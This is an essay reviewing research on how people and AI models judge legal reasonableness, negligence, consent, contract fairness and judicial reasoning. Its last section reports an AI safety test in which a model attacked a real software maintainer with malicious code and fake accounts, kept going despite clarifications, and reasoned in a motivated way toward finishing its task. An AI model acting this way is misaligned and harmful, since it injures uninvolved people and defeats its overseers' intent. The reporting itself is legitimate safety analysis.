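In 2018 the legal scholar Kevin Tobia published three studies of how people estimate quantities, such as the number of days someone takes to accept a contract or the interest rate on a loan. Some participants estimated the average quantity, others the ideal one, and others the reasonable or "legally reasonable" one. Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, reports that estimates of the reasonable and "legally reasonable" quantities fell between those of the average and the ideal. Tobia concluded that reasonableness depends partly on statistics and partly on what is good.

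A survey of common practice would therefore give an agent only one end of a range. Suppose people think that technicians test an update for one hour on average, and that six hours would be ideal. Tobia's result implies that they will call something between one and six hours reasonable. To narrow that range, the agent would need to know what people consider ideal, which depends on what they value, and how much weight they give the ideal relative to the average.

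The averages in Tobia's study were also the participants' own estimates. Most jurors know little about server maintenance, so their idea of normal practice could be far from what technicians do.

### What other people do

Jaeger ran four experiments on how people judge negligence. In the first, 99 people played jurors in four short cases. In one, a company called Dolman Transportation hauled chemicals in ordinary trucks, and a man suffered burns in an accident that trucks with reinforced sides would have prevented. Some participants read that 90% of those in Dolman's position would have bought the reinforced trucks, and others read that only 10% would have. The reinforced trucks would have saved society an expected $50,000. They cost either $25,000 or $75,000 extra, depending on the version, so they were worth buying only at the lower price.

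Participants judged defendants much more harshly for leaving out a precaution that most others would have taken, but whether the precaution was worth its cost made no significant difference. Jaeger concluded from all four experiments that judgments of care consistently depended on what other people do and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. But only two of the experiments gave participants any information about cost. The other two compared a version of the standard based on what the average person does with a more demanding version. Jaeger found that people may use either, depending on the context.

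These mock jurors seem more willing to excuse conduct that is common in a trade than Learned Hand was when he held the tugs without radios responsible. That would make an agent's job easier, because it can find out what most hospitals do without weighing a patient's life against their privacy.

But new kinds of work have no common practice, and once AI agents do most of a job, they create the practice that people will judge them by. Suppose 90% of hospitals use copies of one agent, and every copy tests updates for five minutes. Five minutes is then the common practice, and jurors who rely on custom may accept it even if all the copies are making the same mistake.

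### Costs and risks

In 2022 Shoham Choshen-Hillel, Ehud Guttel and Alon Harel asked people about a farmer whose spray might damage the neighbours' trees. People were more likely to call the spraying unreasonable when it risked more than it gained. They were also more forgiving of a farmer who sprayed to avoid losing $5,000 of fruit than of one who sprayed to grow an extra $5,000 worth.

In five new experiments with 1,046 people, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2025, Jaeger gave participants no information about what others do. In the first experiment, a farmer named Dylan uses a cheap method that causes a landslide, which destroys a neighbour's barn. Depending on the version, a safer method would have cost $6 or $100,000 more, the chance of a landslide was 0.2% or 20%, and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000. Each participant read one version and rated Dylan's negligence from 1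 to 8.

The average rating was 5.9 when the safer method cost $6 more and 4.3 when it cost $100,000 more. The average was 5.6 when a landslide was likely and 4.7 when one was unlikely. The value of the barn made almost no difference to the ratings.

Many participants' judgments differed greatly from those the Hand formula would give. A 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn is an expected loss of $800, so under the formula nobody should spend $100,000 to avoid it. Yet 44% of those who read this version thought Dylan was negligent for not spending the money. In another experiment, a man built a cricket field beside a park without putting up a safety net. Even when the net would have cost $14,400 to prevent an expected $6 of harm, 69% of participants considered him negligent.

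The likelihood of harm affected judgments in all five experiments, the cost of the precaution affected them in four, and the severity of the harm affected them in only one. In the experiment where cost did not affect judgments, the defendant was a company, and Jaeger suggests that people may be less willing to excuse a company for avoiding an expensive precaution. In the last experiment, participants read what a cost-benefit analysis recommended, and the likelihood of harm still had its own effect.

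Jaeger thinks that information about custom may have masked the effect of cost in the 2021 experiments. Those experiments also used costs of $25,000 and $75,000, which are much closer together than $6 and $100,000. Alternatively, people may simply condemn anyone who skips a very cheap precaution, without comparing costs with benefits.

An agent that applied the Hand formula perfectly would often disagree with these participants. It would agree with them more often if it took into account that people care more about how likely an accident is than about how bad it would be.

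Developers shouldn't expect people to explain their own standards accurately, though. In the landslide experiment, participants said the barn's value had influenced them about as much as the chance of a landslide, but it had hardly influenced them. An agent would probably learn more from people's judgments than from the reasons they give.

Cost, likelihood and severity together never accounted for more than 21% of the variation in ratings in these experiments. Some of the rest may be disagreement between participants. Jaeger suggests that people may have been harsh because every defendant knew about the risk beforehand. The participants decided alone after reading a short story, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and then argue with each other.

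### Nearly 10,000 simulated decisions

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments using language models in place of the human participants. Eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek's R1, made a total of nearly 10,000 simulated decisions about negligence, consent and contracts.

Asking a model directly what is reasonable tests very little, because the answer might be repeated from a textbook or be a guess at what the experimenter wants. Arbel therefore started a new session for each version of a story, so that no session included both versions, and then compared the average answers. Arbel ran each test with and without invented characters for the models to play, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education who leans Democrat. The results below come from the runs with characters, except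 where the table shows both.

The negligence test used Jaeger's 2021 cases. The table shows how many points harsher the judgments became, on a 21-point scale, when the missing precaution was common and when it was worth its cost:

| What changed | People | Models playing characters | Models without characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of others take the precaution, not 10% | 5.0 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

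Custom affected judgments more than cost did, both for people and for every model except Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in the models that played characters, the effect of custom was about twice as large as in people, and the effect of cost was about four times as large. Mistral Medium was closest to people on the two measures combined.

Arbel argues that the models can't just be reciting doctrine, because textbooks teach that custom is only evidence and that costs and benefits should decide. This is a good argument against memorization of doctrine. However, Jaeger's results had been public for about four years, and a model could have learned from them, or from articles about them, that custom matters most to people. Starting new sessions wouldn't remove what the model learned in training. Arbel acknowledges that such leakage remains possible.

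Jaeger's later experiments found that people do respond to cost in some circumstances, which makes the models' sensitivity to cost look less like a mistake. The estimate of 1.1 points for people is also imprecise. Arbel calculates that the true figure could be as high as about 2.6, still well below the models' 4.4, and suggests repeating the human experiment with more people.

The consent test came from research by Roseanna Sommers. A customer buys something only to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the item is, saying that a camera is a bicycle. In the other, the clerk lies about the points. People said the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought the customer had consented more in that version. Seven of the eight models reproduced each of these two results.

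The ratings themselves were very different, though. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the customer's consent at 4.7 after the lie about the points, leaning slightly toward consent, while the models averaged 2.4, leaning strongly against it. An agent could know which lie people think undermines consent more and still misjudge whether they think the customer consented. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models reluctant to find consent where there has been deception.

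The contract test, based on work by Sommers and Meirav Furth-Matzkin, concerned a company that promises "no fee" and then charges $2.99 for each payment under a clause in the small print. People thought a court was fairly likely to enforce the fee, were less sure that the customer had agreed to it, and considered it unfair. All eight models ranked the three answers in the same order. Sommers and Furth-Matzkin had also asked people from Harvard and Yale law schools. Five of the eight models were closer to the general public than to the law school group, but with so few models this could easily be chance.

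Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying which factors tend to matter than at estimating how much they matter. That can be enough for a lawyer preparing for trial, who may only want to know whether jurors will care more about custom or about cost. The hospital's agent also needs to estimate how much, because even if it correctly predicts that people will expect it to spend less time on testing after an attack on the hospital next door, it still has to choose between one hour and four.

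### Twenty-five questions for 26 models

In September 2026 Patel and colleagues reported a comparison across many more areas of law, in which they asked directly for amounts. They took 13 questions from Tobia and added 12 of their own, such as how long a police traffic stop should take and how many hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone. They surveyed 500 people online. About half were asked what amount would be reasonable and the rest what would be ideal, so the human figures below come from roughly 250 people. They also asked 26 models from six companies each question 20 times.

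On two questions, about delays in construction and about inappropriate comments by a coworker, they found no significant difference between people and models. On 23 of the 25, the overall pattern of answers differed by more than chance would explain, but the gap was very large on only four. Patel and colleagues conclude that models broadly track human judgments of reasonableness. They also point to some differences in the typical (median) answers:

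| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

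The paper says that no average answer from the models is "wildly divergent" from the human average, but this is hard to accept for immigrant detention. On that question, a randomly picked model answer would give a longer period than a randomly picked human answer about 94% of the time.

Patel and colleagues see signs in these answers that models favour the government and perhaps companies. The evidence of favouring the government is stronger, since models did so on all three questions about holding or trying people, but they would let a city charge less for a demonstration permit than people would. The evidence about companies is mixed. Models allowed technology companies fewer data breaches and builders smaller cost overruns than people did. Patel and colleagues didn't design the questions to detect such a bias, but they plan to add some for that purpose.

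Some of these answers may come from the law. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, which is also the models' typical answer. A model that repeated this number would be far from public opinion but close to the statute, which might be better for an agent trying to follow the law.

### One answer where people give many

The models' answers also varied much less than people's on most questions. Their answers were almost always 24 hours when the question was how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. At least half of their answers about the demonstration permit were exactly $50, while at least half of the human answers differed from the human median by $75 or more. Patel and colleagues describe the models as treating a standard like a rule.

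Here too the models may have learned an actual rule. California's landlord statute presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice unless the evidence shows otherwise. The exception matters because a day's notice may be far too long if a pipe has burst. A model that has learned only the 24-hour figure has not learned that what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances.

Uniform answers could also mislead an agent about how much people disagree, which it needs to estimate to choose a safety margin. Suppose the hours of testing that juries would require for an update are spread evenly around ten. An agent that asks a model 20 times how long to test the update and gets "ten hours" every time might treat ten hours as safe, even though half the juries would require more. Asking several different models may not help much, since models from all six companies clustered on 24 hours for the landlord.

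However, the models disagreed with each other far more than people did about immigrant detention and how inaccurate a used car's odometer may be. So the agent can't correct for the problem by always assuming that people disagree more than models do.

Patel and colleagues also found that, across all 25 questions together, the models' answers were closer to those of men than of women, of white than of non-white people, of people over 45 than of younger people, and of people with a bachelor's degree than of those without one. The differences were small. For example, on a measure where identical patterns score 1, the models scored 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women. Patel and colleagues ran thousands of simulated comparisons, which can make even a tiny gap statistically significant.

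The groups of people didn't differ much from each other either. Patel and colleagues found clear differences on only three questions. Men gave higher figures than women for interest rates and permit prices, and graduates gave higher figures for lawyers' fees than people with less education. Every family of models gave answers on fees that were closer to the graduates' answers.

### What the short questions leave out

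Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better or worse. Patel and colleagues also asked very short questions that left out the circumstances a real standard depends on, and told the models to reply with a number and no reasoning. This format made the answers easy to compare and resembles how people often question a chatbot. But a jury hears days of evidence about one accident, and the hospital's agent would have logs, threat reports and time to think. Quick guesses about an average case are weak evidence of how well a model would weigh the details of a particular one.

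Patel and colleagues argue that models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training, whereas they will have seen the minimum age for a US senator. That seems right for odd questions, such as how many new partners a divorced parent may introduce to a child in a year, but wrong for questions about landlords' notice. Tobia's 13 questions had also been in print since 2018, so models may have seen them in training.

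The familiar subjects also limit how well the results test the same-problem claim, which predicts that a model without a full grasp of values will make more errors as the facts move away from decided cases. A model has been trained on thousands of arguments about landlords, late builders and hidden fees, so both claims predict good answers on these subjects.

A better test would start with an invented case and change it in steps. Researchers could begin with a technician who tests an update for an hour, then have software do the testing, and then add the simulated hospital that runs through thousands of days in a few minutes. At each step, they would ask several hundred people and several models whether the contractor was careful. If the gap between people's and models' answers stayed the same across the steps, that would be good evidence for the narrower-problem claim. If the gap grew, researchers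 could check whether it grew less for the models that best match people on moral questions outside the law.

Neither study made that last comparison, but Arbel cites earlier research by Danica Dillion and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.95 between a model's moral judgments and people's. Models may therefore do well on legal reasonableness because they have already learned a great deal about what people value in general. This would fit the same-problem claim, though it would also mean that much of the problem was already solved.

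### When matching the public is the right answer

Even a model that matched the public's judgments perfectly would not always apply the law correctly. Arbel divides tests of reasonableness into three kinds, by how much they depend on what people think.

Some tests are descriptive, because they depend on what ordinary people believe or understand. In consumer law, for example, a court may have to decide whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer. An answer that matches the public's view is then legally correct, as long as it reflects the relevant part of the public. Arbel's main example is a 1999 case about a television advertisement that seemed to offer a fighter jet for Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood ruled that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously, but Arbel notes that Pepsi was aiming at teenagers and that the judge had no way to check what they thought.

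The models' slight resemblance to older and better-educated people is a disadvantage in such cases. Some American courts judge debt collectors' letters by how an unsophisticated consumer would read them, and a model that interprets a letter as a graduate would may miss what confuses that consumer. Arbel also warns that a model's information about public opinion ends with its training data, so it could be out of date where attitudes are changing quickly.

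Other tests are normative by design. Arbel puts the Hand formula in this group, along with constitutional tests that protect people even when the majority would not. Matching the public's answer on these tests does not prove that an answer is correct. For example, Patel and colleagues asked people and models how long police may track a suspect's car by GPS without a warrant. The typical person and the typical model gave fairly similar answers, both above zero. Both were probably too generous to the police, because the US Supreme Court held in 2012 that attaching a tracker to a suspect's car is a search, which normally requires a warrant.

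To apply a normative test, an agent has to learn the principle from legal sources and apply it to the case. If those sources don't settle the case, knowing what most people think won't settle it either, although Arbel suggests that a judge who departs from public opinion should at least say so.

Negligence, consent and the interpretation of contracts depend partly on what people do and expect, and partly on what they ought to do or are entitled to rely on. Public opinion is evidence on these questions but doesn't settle them.

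The strength of the evidence depends largely on who decides the case. Jurors are members of the public, so a model that matched the public's judgments would usually predict the verdict well in an American negligence case. It would go wrong where judges decide the question themselves instead of leaving it to the jury, as the Washington Supreme Court did when it held the eye doctors negligent for following their profession's custom.

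In contract disputes, judges decide more of the questions, and public opinion is a worse guide to how a court will rule. American judges, not juries, decide whether a term is unconscionable. Sommers and Furth-Matzkin found that ordinary people, more than the law school respondents, expect courts to enforce the hidden $2.99 fee. If a company's agent drafts that contract using a model that matches the public, the agent may conclude that the fee is unfair but enforceable, and include it. A model whose judgments were closer to a lawyer's would have warned the company that a court might strike it out, and a value-aligned agent might have refused to hide the fee.

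## AI models as judges: standards, precedent and sympathy

Since judges rule on unconscionability, an agent that drafts or signs contracts needs to reason more like a judge than like a juror. Researchers have tested whether language models can reason like judges by giving them cases that real judges had decided in earlier experiments. These cases included precedents and legal arguments, unlike short survey questions about what is reasonable.

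### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal based on a real case from an international tribunal. Different judges read different versions of the file. The lower court's decision agreed with a precedent in some versions and conflicted with one in others. The defendant was sympathetic in some versions and unsympathetic in others, a difference that was legally irrelevant.

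The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rate at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would influence the judges more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned what the defendants were like.

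Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. (Eric Posner is the son of Richard Posner, the judge in the Milwaukee lease case.) The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, as with students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal materials and ignores everything else.

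The contrast with human judges may be smaller than it looks. If about half the judges read about each defendant, a gap of 45 percentage points is only about seven judges, and a later experiment on 61 judges found no sympathy effect. Spamann and Klöhn also describe their precedent as weak. A good judge might rightly give it little weight, so GPT-4o's strong response wasn't necessarily better legal reasoning.

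### Which state's law governs a car accident

The later experiment compared a rule with a standard. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked the 61 federal judges to decide an invented car accident case in which either Kansas or Nebraska law might apply. Some judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. Others had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where the standard is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

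The standard comes from another of the American Law Institute's summaries of American law. It lists four contacts: where the injury happened, where the careless conduct happened, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them is centred. The court weighs these by their importance to the question in dispute.

Posner and Saran gave the case to newer models in *Silicon Formalism: Rules, Standards, and Judge AI* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the legally correct state 100% of the time under both the rule and the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. The judges chose the correct state 52% of the time. Klerman and Spamann report that judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard.

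This standard demands little value judgment, so a perfect score on it supports the narrower-problem claim less than it seems to. Suppose two Nebraskans crash into each other in Kansas, and Kansas limits damages for pain and suffering while Nebraska doesn't. The injury and the careless driving both happened in Kansas, but both drivers live in Nebraska and any relationship between them is centred there, so counting each state's contacts with the case gives a tie.

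To break the tie, a court can ask what each state would gain from having its law apply. Meier notes in *Simplifying Choice-of-Law Interest Analysis* that modern doctrine encourages judges to consider such interests. A limit on damages mainly protects defendants and their insurers, so Kansas has little reason to apply its limit when both drivers come from Nebraska. This takes more than counting, but an agent can learn the limit's purpose, like the park rule's, without deciding whether limiting damages is fair. Courts have also decided many similar cases, often by applying the law of the state where both parties live.

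The experimenters could mark answers right or wrong because they designed the case so that existing law pointed to one state. Existing law is rarely that clear about whether an hour of software testing was enough. GPT-5 may also have learned the answer in training, because the experiment on judges had been public since at least 2023.

### Is departing from the letter a mistake?

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran define an error as a departure from the law, but they acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may simply be using the discretion the standard gives. They say human discretion is sometimes bumbling but also makes the law less harsh, and they leave open whether flawless formalism makes a model a better or worse judge.

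Posner and Saran had raised the same question about GPT-4o. They thought the answer might depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges are for. They pointed out that GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal much as students did, and that most people wouldn't consider those students qualified to be judges. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that when a case could go either way, he wanted a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

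The experiments only modestly support this defence of human judges. Klerman and Spamann found that judges sometimes avoided limits on damages and slightly favoured the injured person, which is consistent with softening harsh laws. But in their own summary, published by Lutzi (2023), they also report that judges who were supposed to use the South Dakota standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident. Those judges seem to have been falling back on a familiar rule more than showing mercy.

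Other researchers see the models' consistency as an advantage. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared criminal sentences from models and judges, treating the judges' average as the best available guide to the right sentence. It reports that every model came closer to this average than the judges did. Defendants have good reason to want sentences that don't depend on which judge they get. But middling answers score best on this measure, and a judge's departure from the average counts as inaccurate even if the judge noticed something important. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen criticize the broader claim that language models can make judging more objective.

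Formalism is attractive in a law-following agent because a contractor couldn't talk the agent out of its legal duties by appealing to sympathy. But an agent that relies on forecasts of court rulings also has to know what influences those rulings. In his lecture, Posner called the gap between how judges justify decisions and how they make them the "paradox of the official story". Models learn mostly from the justifications. A model trained on the 31 judges' written reasons would have learned that precedent mattered and the defendant's character didn't, although the votes showed the opposite.

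Developers might still prefer the official account of how judges decide, because sympathy for a war criminal should not affect a forecast of what an honest court would do. The choice is harder with a standard such as unconscionability, because a customer's poverty may be legally relevant and the agent must decide which of its sympathetic reactions the law allows.

### Spotting unfair terms in consumer contracts

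European consumer law provides a test closer to good faith. Under a 1993 European Union directive, a contract term that the consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights that disadvantages the consumer. An annex gives a non-exhaustive list of terms that may be unfair.

Researchers have worked on detecting such terms automatically since 2017. For an early system called CLAUDETTE, lawyers labelled clauses in 50 online terms of service, and software learned to predict the labels. *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection* (Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the data with 142 contracts. The lawyers looked for nine kinds of clause, such as those letting a company change the contract on its own, delete a customer's content or send disputes to a distant court.

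For most of these kinds of clauses, the lawyers' guidelines had already turned the standard into something close to a rule. A clause always counts as at least potentially unfair if it lets the company unilaterally change the contract or end the service, or if it binds customers simply because they use the service. In five of the nine categories, all 1,876 labelled clauses count as unfair, so a system that recognizes the topic gets the right answer without judging fairness. Even the category about distant courts mostly requires comparing the court's location with the consumer's home.

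Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Text to Trust*, tested several models on CLAUDETTE's data. Some had trained on the lawyers' labels, while others received only a short prompt describing seven or so signs of unfairness. The last column below follows from the scores that Juttu and colleagues report:

| Model | Unfair clauses caught | Fair clauses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small model trained on the labels | 89% | about 11% |
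| SaulLM, a legal model trained on the labels | 98% | about a third |
| o3-mini, prompt only | 91% | about 15% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 89% | about 26% |

The gap between BERT and the prompted models is smaller than Juttu and colleagues' comparison suggests. They conclude that the prompted models flag too much, because only 29% to 43% of the clauses those models flagged were unfair, compared with 89% for BERT. But only about one clause in nine was unfair in the prompted models' test, while the scores imply that about half were unfair in BERT's. On the prompted models' more realistic mix, only about half of BERT's flags would be correct, so OpenAI's o3-mini, which had no labelled examples, was not far behind.

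Lawyers don't always agree about these clauses either. For *AGB-DE* (2024), Braun and Matthes had consumer protection lawyers assess German contracts. On an initial sample, two experts agreed on 76% of the clauses. Their disagreements were all about how to interpret statutes or court rulings, not about what the clauses meant. Many involved vague legal terms, such as the German Civil Code's ban on "unreasonably long" payment deadlines. The lawyers then agreed on interpretations and decided to favour the consumer when in doubt.

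That policy made the labels more consistent, but a company's lawyers might well have chosen a different one. A model that matches such labels has learned how a particular group of lawyers resolved their doubts. This gives an agent meant to avoid unfair terms a useful safety margin. Matching the labels is weaker evidence that the agent could predict how a court would rule on a clause that divided the lawyers.

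### When the wording changes the verdict

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) found in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models' rulings sometimes depend on whether a lawyer lists the plaintiff's interpretation first or second, which shouldn't affect a judge's ruling. One of their examples comes from a Florida divorce in which the prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the day when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted.

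In an earlier study, Arbel and David Hoffman tested which word an OpenAI model would use to complete a sentence saying which filing counted. "Second" was more than 100 times as likely as "first". When Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the test on the model's successor, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". But if the sentence began "the date of the" instead of "the", "second" was five times as likely as "first".

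Turning the question into multiple choice didn't help. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A about 91% of the time whichever filing it stood for, and one version of Anthropic's Claude 3 did so at least 94% of the time. GPT-4o, which had ignored sympathy in the war crimes appeal, was less sensitive to the order of the options but responded to the spouses' names. It chose the second filing 24% of the time when Mark was paying Jennie and 47% of the time when Jennie was paying Mark. These percentages count only immediate answers, so GPT-4o might have reached the same conclusion in both versions after reasoning at length.

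Other tests of legal interpretation found similar problems. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing a question's format could completely change a model's conclusion, and that models' answers correlated weakly to moderately with people's. In *Beyond Words*, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with a federal appeals court in four of eight cases about whether a legal text was ambiguous, which is no better than random guessing.

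Prompts also affect judgments of fairness. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025), a more assertive prompt made Gemini 1.5 Flash call more clauses "clearly unfair" instead of "potentially unfair", which corrected some mistakes and introduced others. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (2025) used software to search for better prompts. The first prompt relied on the model's existing understanding of fairness, while later ones specified what to look for, such as adequate notice and a fair way to resolve disputes. Some of the improvement from such prompts therefore comes from telling the model more about the standard.

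Even the definite parts of a law, where the meaning of good faith isn't at issue, can cause disagreement. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares how two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5, translated the EU's unfair terms article into formal logic. Under the article, a term counts as not negotiated if the company drafted it in advance and the consumer couldn't influence it. A company that claims otherwise must prove it. GLM-5.1 treated either provision as enough to show that a term wasn't negotiated, while Kimi-K2.5 required both.

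Most of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be more consistent. An agent can guard against the problem by asking the same question in several ways and taking more care when the answers differ. But this won't reveal an error that all the answers share. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that several models may agree only because they all tend to choose the first option. Developers also have to stop the agent from rewording a question until it gets permission to skip a test.

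### Cases without a precedent to follow

In the mock trials, the experimenters gave the models the relevant law, and in the contract tests, lawyers had already decided which kinds of clause to look for. Panarelli and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a few examples raised GPT-3.5's score at classifying unfair terms from 41 to 65 out of 100. GPT-5's perfect score shows that a model can apply a standard very reliably when someone has supplied the legal materials and earlier decisions make the answer clear. This is good evidence for the narrower-problem claim in cases that precedent covers.

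CLAUDETTE's data count any clause outside its nine categories as fair, so they can't show how well a model would judge other kinds of clauses. Suppose a company's terms let it clone the voice of anyone who phones customer service and sell the copy to advertisers. A system could label every clause in the data correctly and still fail to flag this one as unfair.

A better test would use rulings that created a new duty or exception after a model's training ended. Researchers could give the model only the earlier cases and see whether it reached the new result. Formalism might hurt a model's performance on this test, as it probably would have if a model had been asked to predict Harish Bhasin's victory over Can-Am from earlier precedents alone.

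## What AI agents do when a duty of care falls on them

The models in those tests only had to give an answer. An agent also has a task to finish, and taking care may prevent it from finishing. Researchers can therefore learn more about whether agents tend to act on what they know by watching them work.

### A security exercise that reached a stranger

The best-documented case is a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise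 in ways that affected real people and organizations.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. No real-world harm resulted.

Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution. AISI also hadn't thought that models with alignment training needed specific instructions not to manipulate people. In effect, it was relying on a standard, just as someone who hires a locksmith to test the office doors doesn't usually add that the neighbours' doors are off limits.

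Planting malicious code in a stranger's software is a crime in many countries, so an agent that believed the maintainer was real would have needed no fine judgment to see that it shouldn't do it. Reasonable care mattered earlier, when the agent had to decide how sure to be that nobody could get hurt. An agent that was 90% sure would still be taking a one-in-ten chance of attacking a stranger to win an exercise, when it would have lost very little by stopping.

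### Sixteen clarifications and one prohibition

In August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). They investigated by replaying the incident in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. In some replays they let the model carry on while another program without internet access invented the results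 of its actions. In others they asked the model about its situation.

When asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope after an average of about four clarifications. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run, where "continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find those three runs concerning, but the other 22 are just as informative about legal standards. Any careful person would have concluded from the 16 clarifications that the attack was wrong, but they didn't change what the agent did. An explicit prohibition usually stopped it. So an agent may obey a rule much more reliably than it acts on a standard, even when it can say what the standard requires.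 However, this is a small experiment on one model, and a rule against attacking strangers should fail far less often than one time in eight.

Other models behaved similarly, though less consistently. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in three models, all of them Anthropic's. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other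 models.

Mythos 5 may never have considered whether it was doing harm until somebody asked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In negligence law, it usually makes little difference whether someone ignored an obvious danger or never thought of it, because failing to think of it is itself careless. The difference matters more to developers, because a well-timed question might be enough to correct an agent that overlooks the danger, whereas an agent that sees it and ignores it needs different motives.

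Developers could ask that question automatically before any risky step. It would work best early in a task, because as the task went on, Mythos 5 more often labeled the maintainer as simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. A separate model with no task to finish might give a better answer.

Mythos 5 failed its principal, AISI, as well as the maintainer, because AISI didn't want the attack either. The agent therefore lacked intent-alignment as well as respect for law, so it was not one of the AI henchmen that O'Keefe and colleagues describe. The incident gives developers no reason to think that law is easier or harder to instil than values. It does support Hernandez Delgado's view that getting an agent to act reliably on any constraint is a large part of the difficulty.

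### Arguments that all favoured finishing the task

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' arguments that the maintainer wasn't real, and listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. In a common one, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer used AI coding tools, although many human programmers use them too. In another, the model treated the project's close match to the theme of the exercise as suspicious, although it had searched for projects on that theme.

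Some of these arguments relied on moral knowledge to excuse the attack. Mythos 5 reasoned that no responsible designer would make an exercise depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. The premise is sensible, and a person with poor values might not have thought of it. But the argument assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which the model needed to establish. Very occasionally, Mythos 5 also treated the maintainer's absence from a list of forbidden targets as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise.

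All the invalid arguments the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they lack information about how the models were trained.

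If this is right, grasp and disposition are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because an agent's wish to finish can distort its view of the facts. Legal standards leave more room for this than a rule such as a speed limit does. An agent in a hurry to install the hospital's update could persuade itself that the attackers are closer than they are, or that the spare machine resembles the patient database closely enough for testing. It would then conclude that five minutes of testing was reasonable, and its forecast of a court's decision would be wrong for the same reason.

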